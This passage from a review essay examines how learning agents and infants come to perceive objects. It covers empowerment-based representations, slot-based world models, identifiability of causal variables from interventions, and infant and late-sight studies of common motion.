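The traffic light cancels out as well, so this comparison produces no feature for it. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues saw the effect in DoorKey, a game in which the agent fetches a key to open a door. The agent needs to know the door's position, which varies between games, but cannot change it. No learned feature tracked the door's vertical position. On average across all the game's variables, the matching feature accounted for 57% of a variable's variation. Without the comparison with doing nothing, the figure was 51%, a difference within the spread between training runs.

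Some things that an agent cannot change still affect what it can do. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study agents that maximise empowerment, which measures how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. For a starting state $s_0$, it is

$$\max_{p(z \mid s_0)} I(Z; S^+ \mid s_0),$$

where $Z$ is the skill the agent uses, $S^+$ is a later state and $I$ is the information that one gives about the other. An agent that can reliably reach any of four rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits. If two of the rooms are locked, it has 1 bit. A representation of what the agent can do next must therefore distinguish a locked door from an open one, even if the agent has no key.

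Bastankhah and colleagues prove that empowerment can produce representations that ignore anything the agent neither controls nor needs for control. They also prove that these representations keep everything relevant to control if the relevant parts of the world behave predictably and are sufficiently connected, but that this guarantee fails in some environments. In simulations of mazes, a walking robot and a kitchen, they added random noise to the agent's observations. The learned representation varied roughly a thousand times more with the real state than with the noise, and agents using it earned more reward than agents using the noisy observations.

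The noise in these tests never mattered to a task. A traffic light does matter, because it affects where the car should go, but it doesn't limit where the car can go. Bastankhah and colleagues' definition therefore makes the light irrelevant to control, and their theorem lets the agent ignore it. An agent that learns only from its own influence could discard information about the light, even though it would keep information about the locked door.

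Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built a small test of the traffic-light case. Each image was 12 by 12 pixels, with a 3 by 3 patch in one corner that showed one of two values. The rest was a pattern that moved predictably. Pendharkar varied whether the agent's action could change the patch and whether the patch determined the rewarded action, in all four combinations. When the agent couldn't control the patch, a coin flip set the patch's value at every step.

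Pendharkar then trained the same encoder with several objectives and tested whether a simple classifier could read the patch's value from the encoder's features, where guessing would score 0.50. Most of the objectives are forms of JEPA, in which a network predicts its own features of the next image instead of the pixels. Two variants also learn to infer which action the agent took. For the table's inverse-dynamics row, the agent chose the rewarded action most of the time.

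| Training objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predict features | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Predict features, given the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Predict features, controllability variant | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Predict features, inverse dynamics, mostly correct actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
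| Predict features and reward | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

None of the prediction objectives kept the uncontrollable, relevant patch without outside information about the right action. With random actions, inverse dynamics scored only 0.52 on it. Enlarging the network from 16 to 1,024 features raised the accuracy of plain prediction only from 0.51 to 0.56. Labelling 2% of the steps with their reward gave an accuracy of 0.77, and labelling 5% gave 1.00.

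The table supports only a narrow conclusion about control. Plain prediction lost the controllable patch too, so it failed because the patch was hard to predict, not because the agent couldn't move it. The controllability variant's 0.67 averages one successful training run and two near chance. The clearest evidence is in the inverse-dynamics row, where the encoder kept both controllable patches and dropped the uncontrollable, irrelevant one. It kept the uncontrollable, relevant patch only because the agent was already responding to it, so the agent's actions revealed the patch, as a car's braking reveals a red light.

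Pendharkar did not test the selectivity objective. Its decoder might preserve the light, since reconstructing the image preserved every patch in these tests, but a small light could still be lost in a more cluttered image because there would be much more detail to encode.

### Agents that look for things to move

An agent can learn what it controls only if it tries the right actions. Bengio and colleagues suggested that agents could explore as people do, by playing with objects they do not yet know how to control. The agent in *COBRA* (Watters, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) learned to seek out objects, although it received rewards for being surprised rather than for gaining control.

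COBRA's world was a simulated touchscreen with up to seven coloured shapes. The agent moved a shape by clicking on it and then clicking again to indicate a direction. Clicking on the background did nothing. Because each shape covered only about 1.7% of the screen, an agent that clicked at random rarely moved anything and learned little.

COBRA used one network to predict the result of each pair of clicks and another to choose clicks for which the prediction was likely to be wrong. The result of clicking on the background was easy to predict, so the second network learned to click on shapes, which gave the first network the examples it needed to improve. The agent then learned tasks such as sorting shapes by colour. It predicted the results of several candidate actions and chose the one with the highest expected reward.

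COBRA needed 100 to 1,000 rewarded steps for most tasks. MPO, a standard algorithm that does not predict the results of its actions, needed between 1 million and 100 million, even when Watters and colleagues gave it COBRA's trained vision network and exploration policy. COBRA therefore needed fewer steps at this stage mainly because it predicts and plans.

COBRA learned to separate shapes from still images, before it began moving them. Watters and colleagues trained its vision network on two million still frames to divide each image into slots, where a slot is a set of numbers that describes one object. This solves the binding problem for the shapes, because a slot holds an object's position, colour and outline together. The vision network stayed fixed during exploration, so nothing the agent learned about movement could change the division, and two shapes that always moved together would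 still have had a slot each.

Surprise is also a poor guide in a world with real randomness, as Watters and colleagues acknowledge. An agent might keep watching a flickering screen because it can never predict the next image.

More recent systems direct curiosity towards touch. A gripper one centimetre above a cup is in almost the same position as one pressing on it, but the robot can learn about grasping only from the second. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026), a simulated robot tries to predict touch along with its other signals. This draws it towards contact, and it learns to grasp objects without any reward for grasping. *ContactExplorer* (2026) rewards a robot hand for new combinations of finger and surface region. This encourages varied handling, but someone must first specify which surface belongs to the object.

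*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 ways to reward exploration. Each agent learned a world model, a network that predicts the results of its actions, and the researchers tested how useful the model was for later tasks. Curiosity, which rewards surprise or uncertainty, worked best overall, especially when the model also learned to reconstruct its observations. Rewards for control, which encourage an agent to produce outcomes that it can reliably tell apart, did less well. Many of them beat random exploration when the agent received measurements of its own joints, but many gave no benefit in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agent saw only as images. Even the best method in Craftax reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained directly on the task.

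Keller and colleagues suspect that the usual ways of estimating control break down with images. If so, seeking control may still be a sound way for agents to explore, but current versions of it work less well than simple curiosity when agents learn from images, which is where they most need to discover objects.

### Whether object structure improves control

In a world model with slots, the agent predicts how each object will change and plans with those predictions. In *Slot-MPC*, Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) used four simulated robot tasks to test what the slots contribute. Their system starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations, then uses its world model to improve the planned actions until the predicted slots match the slots from a picture of the goal. They ran each version 50 times per task.

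| Version | Press a button | Pull a lever | Stack blocks | Fit a square nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With slots | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Without slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| With slots, imitation only | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |

On the button and lever tasks, slots changed the result by only one or two successes in 50, which could easily be chance. They helped substantially on stacking and nut fitting, where the robot must position one object correctly relative to another. Most of this gain appeared even when the robot imitated the demonstrations without planning, and planning added two or three successes per task. Slots therefore seem to have helped mainly by giving the policy a better description of the scene.

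Slots also made planning much faster. DINO-WM, a world model that predicts features for each image patch rather than for each object, took about 144 seconds per planning step, compared with under half a second for Slot-MPC. Part of the speedup comes from a more efficient search, but slots also reduce each scene's description from 75,264 numbers to 512. DINO-WM failed every attempt at the four tasks.

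DINO-WM did much better in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026). The tests there used shorter plans, and Spieler and colleagues also found that DINO-WM's success falls as the horizon grows. In the main test, a disc had to push a T-shaped block into position. Planning success rose as the slots matched the objects more closely, then levelled off. A model with clean slots succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 74.7% for one whose slots mixed objects with the background. But the model with mixed slots reached 85.3% when it also received the disc's position and had to predict hidden slots from the others during training.

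Nazirjonov and colleagues also changed the colours and sizes of objects after training. The model with clean slots was the most robust, but DINO-WM nearly matched it. Both use similar features from a network trained on a large collection of images, which probably explains much of their robustness. A model trained from scratch did far worse. When the shape of the disc or block changed, all the models failed, because a new shape responds differently to a push.

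Object structure has improved control in some demanding tasks, but these results do not show that an agent should divide the world according to what it can control. The slots in both studies come from networks that learned to reconstruct images or image features from recordings, without using the agent's actions to decide which parts of a scene belong together. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns to segment objects while it plays simple games, but reports tests only on objects such as single-coloured polygons.

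In one of Nazirjonov and colleagues' simulations, the robot arm and its shadow shared a slot. A selectivity score would give little reason to separate them, since the robot cannot move its arm without moving the shadow. If the robot could also move the lamp, it could move the shadow while keeping its arm still, and the shadow's position would become a separately controllable factor.

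## Objects as independent causal mechanisms

The robot may be unable to move the arm without moving its shadow, but a person who can reach the lamp can move the shadow alone. So whether two things are separate may depend on how the scene works as well as on what one robot can do. Researchers in causal learning describe this in terms of mechanisms. A mechanism is the way one variable depends on its direct causes, as the shadow's position depends on the arm and the lamp. A mechanism is independent if someone could change it without changing the other parts of the causal process.

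### The principle and its two clauses

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, start from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that a causal process consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Write $X_1, \dots, X_n$ for the variables and $\text{PA}_i$ for the direct causes of $X_i$. The joint probability of all the variables then splits into one factor per mechanism:

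$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \text{PA}_i).$$

According to the principle, changing one of these factors leaves the others unchanged, and knowing some of them gives no information about any other.

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with the altitude $A$ and average temperature $T$ of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Suppose half of the Swiss stations and a fifth of the Austrian ones are on mountains, and in both countries 90% of mountain stations and 20% of valley stations are cold. If we write the joint probability in causal order, as $P(A)\,P(T \mid A)$, only the first factor differs between the countries. In the reverse order, $P(T)\,P(A \mid T)$, both factors differ. In Switzerland, 55% of stations are cold, and 82% of those cold stations are on mountains. In Austria, the corresponding figures are 34% and 53%. The second clause also holds here, since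 knowing how height cools the air doesn't help predict where Austria's stations are.

Schölkopf and colleagues derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from the first clause. Under this hypothesis, a slight change in a situation usually alters only a few of the causal factors, but it may alter many terms of a non-causal factorization at once.

Their example with objects is a robot hand holding a cube. When one finger moves away, the cube falls. Thousands of pixels change, but only two of the variables that describe the scene do, the position of the finger and the position of the cube. Only the mechanism that sets the finger's position has changed. The cube still stays up while the fingers support it and falls when they don't.

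### Why a fork and a knife are two objects

Schölkopf and colleagues describe objects as parts of a scene that "in principle permit separate interventions". A good description of a scene should therefore probably include objects among its building blocks, alongside factors such as lighting and viewing direction.

Many earlier methods instead looked for statistically independent features. A fork and a knife usually appear together, so a method that enforces statistical independence may merge them. They appear together because someone laid the table, but if a guest takes the fork away, the knife stays where it is. The mechanisms that place them can therefore change one at a time, even though the variables are statistically dependent.

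The words "in principle" let the definition cover both the glued cube and each of its corners. Schölkopf and colleagues accept that an object can count as a single entity or as a composition of parts, so their definition does not specify a level of detail.

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) defines objects by their function and leaves open what they really are. An object is a self-contained part of a representation that a person or a network can reuse in other contexts. Smaller parts are easier to reuse, but each piece of a good part should also help to predict the rest. In the paper's example of balloons in front of a forest, seeing half of a balloon is enough for a reasonable guess at the hidden half, but nothing in the forest suggests the presence of a balloon that is completely hidden. Predictability therefore stops at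 the balloon's outline, and a unit made of one balloon and the trees behind it would be useless in any other scene.

Greff and colleagues expect such units to reflect independent causes, so the two definitions will often agree. They can differ because prediction does not require intervention. A learner that has only watched two suitcases on a conveyor belt can predict one from the other and might reasonably store the pair as a unit, although a tug would separate them. Conversely, the glued cube makes a good unit of representation even for a child who cannot move it, because its visible half helps to predict its hidden half but not the grain of the tabletop.

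Greff and colleagues also think the right division into objects depends on the task. Someone who carries a stack of chairs to another room can treat the stack as one object. Counting the chairs requires treating each chair as an object, and repairing a chair may require treating its parts as separate objects. Some divisions don't fit into a hierarchy like this. A page of text can be divided into lines or into sentences, and neither division is finer than the other.

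### What interventions can and cannot separate

Defining objects does not guarantee that a program can find them. The program receives an image $x = g(z)$, where $z$ is the hidden variables, such as positions and colours, and $g$ is the unknown process that turns them into pixels. The variables are identifiable if the data determine $z$ up to relabelling and rescaling. Without further assumptions, unrelated still images never make $z$ identifiable, because infinitely many sets of hidden variables would explain the images equally well.

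Only the right kind of intervention can help. Suppose a cup and a spoon lie on a shelf at positions $z_1$ and $z_2$. One program describes the scene by the two positions, and another by their sum and difference. The table shows by how many centimetres each number changes under four interventions.

| Intervention | Cup, spoon | Sum, difference |
|---|---|---|
| Move both | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Move both differently | 1, 3 | 4, −2 |
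| Move only the cup | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Move only the spoon | 0, 3 | 3, −3 |

If every intervention moves both things, as in the first two rows, both numbers change in either description. Both descriptions then fit the data perfectly, and more examples of the same kind would not favour either. In the last two rows, only one number in the first description changes each time, so a program that expects interventions to be sparse can reject the second.

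Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, turn this into a series of theorems. Their learner sees a scene $x$ and the scenes $\tilde{x}_k$ that result from adding a fixed but unknown change to the hidden variables. It trains an encoder $f$ and at the same time guesses each change $\delta'_k$, so as to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f(\tilde{x}_k) - f(x) - \delta'_k\big\|^2.$$

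The guesses must together cover every direction in which the variables can change, which rules out an encoder that returns only zeros. Ahuja and colleagues also assume that different settings of the hidden variables always produce different images, that the variables are continuous and can take any combination of values, and that the learner knows how many variables there are. Every scene, or at least every group of similar scenes, must undergo the same set of changes.

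How much the learner can recover then depends on the interventions:

- If the changes are varied but not sparse, it recovers the variables only up to a linear mixture, as with the sum and difference.
- If each intervention changes one variable, it recovers every variable up to relabelling, rescaling and a shift of the zero point. It need not know which variable changed or by how much.
- If each intervention changes a block of variables, the blocks do not overlap, and the learner knows which interventions act on the same block, it can separate the blocks but not the variables inside them.
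- If the blocks overlap, it can also separate the part that two blocks share from the parts that they don't.

In the overlapping case, a variable can be identifiable even if nothing ever changes it alone. Suppose an agent pushes two balls around a table. When it pushes the first ball in various directions, both of that ball's coordinates change, so the learner's estimate of the ball's horizontal coordinate may be a mixture $a_1 x_1 + a_2 y_1 + a_3$. The agent also slides both balls sideways at once, by varying amounts. From these pushes alone, the estimate may be a mixture of the two horizontal coordinates, $b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + b_3$. A single estimate has to fit both forms for every arrangement of the balls, so $a_2$ and $b_2$ must be zero and the estimate depends only on $x_1$.

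Ahuja and colleagues used simple pictures of two to four balls to measure how well the learned numbers correlated with the true coordinates, with 1 being a perfect score. The score was at least 0.97 when each intervention changed one coordinate. When each intervention changed two, the score was between 0.71 and 0.87 if the interventions covered only some pairs of coordinates, and between 0.86 and 0.93 if they covered every pair.

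The theorems concern the moment just after the intervention. If the agent pushes a ball to the edge of the table and it falls off, the theorems do not cover the fall, because it comes later. In the example of the finger and the cube, moving the finger is a sparse change of mechanism, but two variables have changed value by the time the cube has fallen. A learner that compared only the first and last pictures would therefore see the finger and the cube change together.

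### Objects that look alike

The assumption that different arrangements never produce the same image fails when a scene contains two identical objects. If two blue balls swap places, no pixel changes. In *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning*, Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023) found that Ahuja and colleagues' method scored almost perfectly when the balls had distinctive colours. With random colours, its score for $k$ balls was at most $1/k$, or 0.25 for four balls.

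Identical balls cause a problem because the encoder lists them in a fixed order, and they have no natural order. If four identical balls at the corners of a square make a quarter turn together, the picture is the same as before, so the encoder has to return the same list of positions. But each ball has moved to its neighbour's corner. At some point during the smooth turn, the encoder must have switched abruptly from one ball to another, and a learner that compares pictures before and after a push can no longer tell which ball moved.

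Mansouri and colleagues first divide the image into slots, then apply the same encoder to each slot and match the slots before and after the intervention. Because the encoder is shared, a push on one ball also provides training signal for encoding the others. They prove that, with $k$ objects, this approach needs $k$ times fewer kinds of intervention. For four balls with two coordinates each, a single encoder of the whole scene would need eight kinds, while an encoder shared between slots would need two.

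In this method, the slots divide the image into objects, and the interventions then separate only the properties of each object, such as its horizontal and vertical position. Mansouri and colleagues assume that objects occupy separate sets of pixels. They call this a pragmatic approximation because what counts as an object often depends on the task or the chosen level of detail.

### Learning from an agent's touch

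An agent in a kitchen rarely applies the same changes to every scene, and *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) does not require it to. The program receives a sequence of images and a record of what the agent did, such as where its arm was, but no information about which variables this affected. Lippe and colleagues assume that each variable behaves in one of two ways at any moment, depending on whether the agent is interacting with it. For instance, a door stays put until the agent pulls it.

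Their theorem has two main conditions. First, every variable needs a distinct interaction pattern. In any given state of the scene, knowing whether the agent is affecting one variable must not be enough to determine whether it is affecting another. This rules out pairs of variables that the agent always affects together and pairs of which it always affects exactly one. Second, the effects of the interactions must vary enough, for example because the effect of a collision depends on how each object was already moving. The theorem also assumes that variables influence one another only from one time step to the next. Under these conditions, a model that perfectly fits the data recovers each variable up to relabelling and a one-to-one change of scale.

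The cup and the lamp in a room show why it helps to assume that each variable has only two modes of behaviour. Suppose that touching either object raises its average value from 0 to 1. The sum of the two averages can then be 0, 1 or 2, and their difference can be −1, 0 or 1. Because the sum and difference each have three possible values, the program can reject a description of the room that uses them as its variables, even though it was never told what the agent touched.

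A few actions can be enough to give each variable a distinct pattern. If the effects of an action do not depend on the state of the scene, $K$ variables can need as few as $\lfloor \log_2 K \rfloor + 2$ different actions, or six for 18 variables, because each variable only needs its own sequence of "affected" and "not affected" across the actions.

Lippe and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot hand with three fingers that touched a cube. On average, the learned variables accounted for 97% of the variation in the true ones, compared with at most 32% for three earlier methods. But the researchers scored the cube's position, rotation and speed as one variable, because any touch affected all three. The three remain mixed, which is a limitation by the theorem's standard, but this grouping is useful for finding objects because the properties that the hand could not affect separately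 all belong to the same cube.

In a simulated kitchen with 18 variables, the figure was 96%, but the program did not cleanly separate an egg from a plate. Lippe and colleagues suspect this is because the agent can pick up only one at a time and the two can never be in the same place. Objects that only tend to appear together, such as a fork and a knife, would be easier to separate.

The program could also recombine what it had learned. In the simulator, the egg cooks the instant the stove comes on, so no training image showed a raw egg over a lit burner. When Lippe and colleagues took the stove's variables from one image and the egg's from another, the program drew that scene. It had learned to represent the stove and the egg as things that could change separately.

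### Objects without interventions

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023), Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues prove that a program can in some cases find objects from still images alone. They replace assumptions about interventions with two assumptions about how a scene produces pixels.

The first, compositionality, is that each pixel depends on at most one object. The second, irreducibility, is that no object splits into parts that vary independently. To define this, they use the matrix $J_S$, which records how the pixels in a set $S$ respond to small changes in the hidden variables. Its rank counts the independent ways in which those pixels can change. Two sets of pixels are independent if

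$$\text{rank}(J_{S_1 \cup S_2}) = \text{rank}(J_{S_1}) + \text{rank}(J_{S_2}),$$

and an object is irreducible if its pixels cannot be divided into two independent sets.

If the two blocks on a rail are free, each has its own position. Each block's pixels can change in one way, and together they can change in two ways. Since $1 + 1 = 2$, the blocks are independent and count as two objects. If the blocks are glued together, one position determines all the pixels. Each block's pixels can still change in one way, but so can all of them together, and since $1 < 1 + 1$, the pair is one object. If each glued block also had a colour that could vary on its own, the separate ranks would sum to $2 + 2$ but the joint rank would be 3, so the pair would still count as one object because the blocks share a position. Brady and colleagues point out that this notion of an object is close to common fate and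 to a Spelke object.

Their theorem covers any encoder that loses no information about the image and whose decoder lets each slot affect only its own pixels. If the encoder also has exactly as many hidden numbers as the scene has variables, each slot must correspond to exactly one true object. The proof shows that a slot covering pixels from two objects would need to hold more numbers than it has room for, so some of the information would have to sit in another slot. That slot would then affect the same pixels, which the decoder doesn't allow.

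Brady and colleagues allow objects to be strongly correlated, but require that every combination of values remain possible. For example, a coffee cup makes a table more likely, although the two are separate objects. Variety in the images thus serves the same purpose as interventions in the other theorems. If the two blocks keep the same distance in every image, there is only one position to recover, but if they sometimes appear further apart, there are two, whether or not anyone is seen moving them.

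Brady and colleagues trained 180 small models on artificial data, and those that met both conditions of the theorem recovered the slots. Three existing kinds of object-learning network, tested on pictures of coloured shapes, also tended to do better the more closely they met the conditions. Real scenes break the assumptions more often, because a single pixel can depend on more than one object. This happens when a spoon is seen through a glass, in reflections, and at the border where one object hides another. A pixel in a shadow on a table also depends on both the table and whatever casts the shadow.

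### Recognising actions on new objects

If objects are independent mechanisms, a program that represents them separately should perform better on unfamiliar cases. *Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with pairs of images taken before and after an action. A network had to name the action, such as opening, breaking or switching on. The test used 100,000 pairs from simulated homes, with 7 actions and 24 types of object, and 2,632 pairs from videos of real kitchens.

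In simulated images of a single object, a standard network identified 96% of actions correctly when tested on familiar combinations of action and object, but only 36% on new combinations of the same actions and objects. A second classifier identified the object type from the network's representation of the action 87% of the time, so the network had apparently learned to guess the action partly from the object. Training the network to remove this information raised accuracy on new combinations to 41%, and training it to represent actions as sparse changes raised accuracy to 47%. Both gains are in the predicted direction, but results varied too much between training runs to be sure of either. The sparse version also needed labels for which parts of the representation each action should affect.

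The next test used scenes with many objects and types of object that the network had not seen in training. The table gives the share of actions named correctly.

| Scenes | Representation | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Whole image | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Simulated | True mask of the changed object | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Simulated | Learned slots, averaged | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Simulated | Learned slots, matched between images | 0.66 | 0.21 |
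| Real | Whole image | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Real | Whole image, CLIP | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Real | Learned groups, averaged | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Real | Learned groups, matched between images | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The true mask helped the network considerably, but it both outlined an object and revealed which of the many objects had changed. Liu and colleagues did not test outlines of all the objects without this hint, so the rise from 0.30 to 0.42 is an upper estimate of what object boundaries contribute.

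Learned slots did worse than no slots, but the comparison is uneven because the whole-image network kept learning during the task, while the slot network was frozen and its slots reproduced the scenes only blurrily. Comparing results from the same frozen network is fairer. In simulation, matching slots between the two images instead of averaging them raised the score on new objects from 0.15 to 0.21, where uniform guessing among seven actions would score 0.14. In real kitchens, matching raised the score by 0.03, about as much as scores varied between runs. Most of the advantage over the basic whole-image network in real kitchens came from pretraining on huge collections of internet images, which CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, also had.

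Later results are more favourable to learned slots, at least in simpler settings. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) found in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* that models with slots can handle new combinations of an object's properties as well as new combinations of objects, though with an important limitation. The planning experiments by Nazirjonov and colleagues suggest that object structure helps most when the slots match the objects closely.

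### Which interventions have to occur

The theorems all assume a set of true hidden variables and give conditions under which a program can recover them. In the experiments, the researchers know the true variables because they wrote the program that drew the balls or simulated the kitchen. Nobody has such a list for a real jar. If a robot only ever lifts the jar with the lid on, the theorems' conditions hold for a world in which the closed jar is one object, but they hold for a world with two objects once the robot learns to unscrew lids, and the program would be right about its data in both cases.

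The program also can't easily discover that its interventions are too limited. Ahuja and colleagues' learner must be given the number of variables in advance, which is a large part of what someone looking for objects wants to find out. Lippe and colleagues avoid this by giving their program more slots than it needs and expecting it to leave the extra ones empty. But a slot needed for a jar's lid would also stay empty until someone opened the jar.

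Liu and colleagues raise the more practical objection that many earlier theorems assume one variable changes while everything else in the scene stays exactly the same. A robot can come close to this with objects it can pick up, but it can't control the daylight or a person walking past, and the camera often moves between real photographs. Liu and colleagues argue that the theorems' guarantees no longer hold in such cases.

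Schölkopf and colleagues write that the granularity of the learned variables depends on which interventions, changes of circumstance and other training signals are available. This is hard to reconcile with their description of objects as things that permit separate interventions "in principle", which includes interventions that nobody can carry out. Philosophers disagree about whether these should count, but only the available interventions can affect what a program learns from data. Under the 2025 theorem of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, for example, an agent recovers only the factors that its own actions can change.

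More kinds of intervention do not always help a program identify objects, either. A program that pushes one ball at a time can learn that there are two balls, but it cannot separate each ball's two coordinates. If it can also slide both balls together, sideways or forwards, it can learn all four coordinates. But its pushes now group the coordinates in two ways, by ball and by direction, and neither grouping is finer than the other. The program could choose between them by checking which coordinates affect the same pixels, as with the two handwritten digits.

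## Whether the learner must act itself or can watch

In Ahuja and colleagues' theorems, something has to move the balls in suitable ways, but it doesn't matter who or what does, because the program sees only the scenes before and after each change. By contrast, according to Kellman and Spelke's *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983), the psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children come to perceive objects by coordinating their own actions over the first two years of life. In his view, an infant who has not yet done this sees only a "tableau" of visible surfaces.

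Piaget's view combines the claims that a learner has to see things move, that someone has to move them, and that the learner has to be the one who does. Some of these claims could be true without the others.

### When common motion misleads

A learner who sees two things move together can update its belief that they are joined with Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

$$\frac{P(\text{joined} \mid \text{motion})}{P(\text{separate} \mid \text{motion})} = \frac{P(\text{joined})}{P(\text{separate})} \times \frac{P(\text{motion} \mid \text{joined})}{P(\text{motion} \mid \text{separate})}.$$

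Two suitcases on a running conveyor belt travel together whether or not a strap joins them. The last fraction is therefore 1, and watching them for an hour does not change the odds. Then the first suitcase drops off the end of the belt while the second is still travelling. Tightly strapped suitcases could not do this, so the watcher now knows that they are separate, although nobody has touched either one.

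A shadow is harder to separate from its owner because it follows the owner in every direction. But a passing cloud removes the shadow and leaves the person, and at a kerb the shadow bends while the person stays upright. Here too, a learner can see the difference between the two without intervening.

An intervention helps because it can rule out a shared cause such as the belt. Finding objects doesn't require intervention, and under Brady and colleagues' assumptions it doesn't even require motion if the still images are varied enough. But a learner that can't intervene has to wait for the shared cause to stop, such as when the belt ends or the cloud passes.

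### Watching somebody else push

Bohg and colleagues write that a robot watching a person push objects can count them but can't judge their weight well, because it doesn't know the force of the push. They add that a human demonstrator can supply information about the action. For example, if the person pushed a ball with a stick that displayed the force, the robot could estimate the ball's weight as well as if it had made the same push itself.

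To find an object's boundary, a watcher mostly needs to know where the force was applied. Suppose a traveller pulls a suitcase off a stationary belt and a second one comes too. If a strap joins them, this always happens. If they are separate, the first drags the second along one time in twenty. The traveller should therefore multiply the odds of a strap by 1/0.05, or 20, and so should a watcher who can see that the traveller is holding only the first suitcase.

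Now suppose the traveller's back hides the suitcases, and the watcher thinks the traveller is equally likely to be holding one or both. The probability that separate suitcases come off together is then $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.525$, so seeing them come off together raises the odds of a strap by a factor of only 1.9.

Sometimes the watcher also needs to know why the other person chose that action. Write $s$ for a possible division of the scene into objects, $a$ for the action and $o$ for its outcome. Then

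$$P(s \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid s, a)\, P(a \mid s)\, P(s).$$

The middle factor is the chance that the agent would choose this action if $s$ were true. A learner that chooses its pushes only from what it has already observed can ignore this factor, because it is the same for every $s$. A learner that watches another person may not be able to ignore it, because that person may know more about $s$ than the watcher does. Suppose half of the jars in a shop have loose lids, and the shopkeeper knows which ones. The shopkeeper lifts the tightly closed jars by the lid and the others by the glass. The watcher never sees a lid come off when a jar is lifted by it, and so may conclude that lids are fixed to jars. If someone lifted jars at random by their lids, the lids would come off about half of the time.

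A watcher who realises that the shopkeeper knows which lids are tight can tell whether a lid is tight from where the shopkeeper's hand goes, even before the jar moves. Video models that learn without acting have the same problem as the watcher and could use the same cue, since most of the hands in their footage belong to people who know what will come loose.

### Infants who have barely begun to reach

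Kellman and Spelke tested whether infants need to coordinate their actions before they can perceive objects. They showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Infants gradually lose interest in a display they see repeatedly, and usually look longer when it changes. Once an infant's looking time had fallen by half, the researchers removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two pieces separated by a 10-centimetre gap. An infant who had perceived a single rod behind the block should look longer at the two pieces.

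The first experiment had 32 infants with an average age of just under four months. For half of them, the rod slid from side to side behind the block, while for the others only the top part moved. The second experiment had 48 infants of about the same age, 16 of whom saw a stationary rod behind the block. The table shows how many seconds longer the infants looked at each test display than at the last showing of the original display.

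| Display with the block | Complete rod | Broken rod |
|---|---|---|
| Both visible ends moved together | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Only the top end moved | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Neither end moved | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The infants treated the two ends as connected only when the ends moved together; matching colour and aligned edges were not enough. The infants who saw the stationary rod did not treat it as two pieces either, and seem to have had no definite idea of what was behind the block.

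For half of the infants in the first experiment, the sliding "rod" was two separate pieces that the apparatus moved in step. Kellman and Spelke report one result for the whole group, but the infants could not see the difference, so many in that half presumably mistook the two pieces for one object, as someone might think two suitcases on a conveyor belt were strapped together.

Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) found that infants of about 16 weeks perceived a rod as a connected object only when the rod itself moved. Moving the infants past a stationary rod, which also shifted its image across their eyes, was not enough. A robot makes the same distinction when it subtracts the effect of its own camera's motion.

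Infants usually start to reach deliberately between four and six months, so these results count heavily against the claim that perceiving objects depends on skilled action. They do not show that the ability is present from birth. Slater and colleagues found in 1990 that newborns treated the visible ends as separate even when the ends moved together. The change over the first four months may come from the maturing of the visual system or from learning, but successful reaching can contribute little to it. Infants of that age do suck things and hold what others put into their hands, so one can't rule out all effects of touch.

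Infants also learn to divide up things that aren't moving. At three months they tend to treat surfaces that touch as one object. Needham and Baillargeon showed infants of four and a half months a yellow tube that touched a blue box, a display that infants of this age find ambiguous. Some infants had briefly looked at the tube or the box by itself beforehand, without touching it. These infants looked longer when the tube and box later moved as one than when they moved separately, which suggests they had expected two objects.

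### People who gained sight late

Unlike infants, older children and adults who gain sight can describe what they see. *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness* (Ostrovsky, Meyers and colleagues, 2009) studied three people in India, aged 7, 13 and 29, who had been blind from birth or soon after until treatment. In a still picture of two overlapping outlines, they tended to see each enclosed patch as a separate object. When the shapes moved, they could group the right parts together.

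All three had handled objects for years before they could see, but this had not taught them to divide up a still picture. About 10 to 18 months later, they could do it for many pictures. Ostrovsky and colleagues suggest that a new viewer first uses motion to see which parts belong together, and then learns what the boundaries look like in still images. Jian and colleagues' network improved in a similar order, learning from masks of moving objects and then segmenting still ones.

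The study strongly supports the importance of motion, but it had only three participants. It also can't isolate the effect of watching, because during those months the participants walked around, picked things up and saw their own hands move them.

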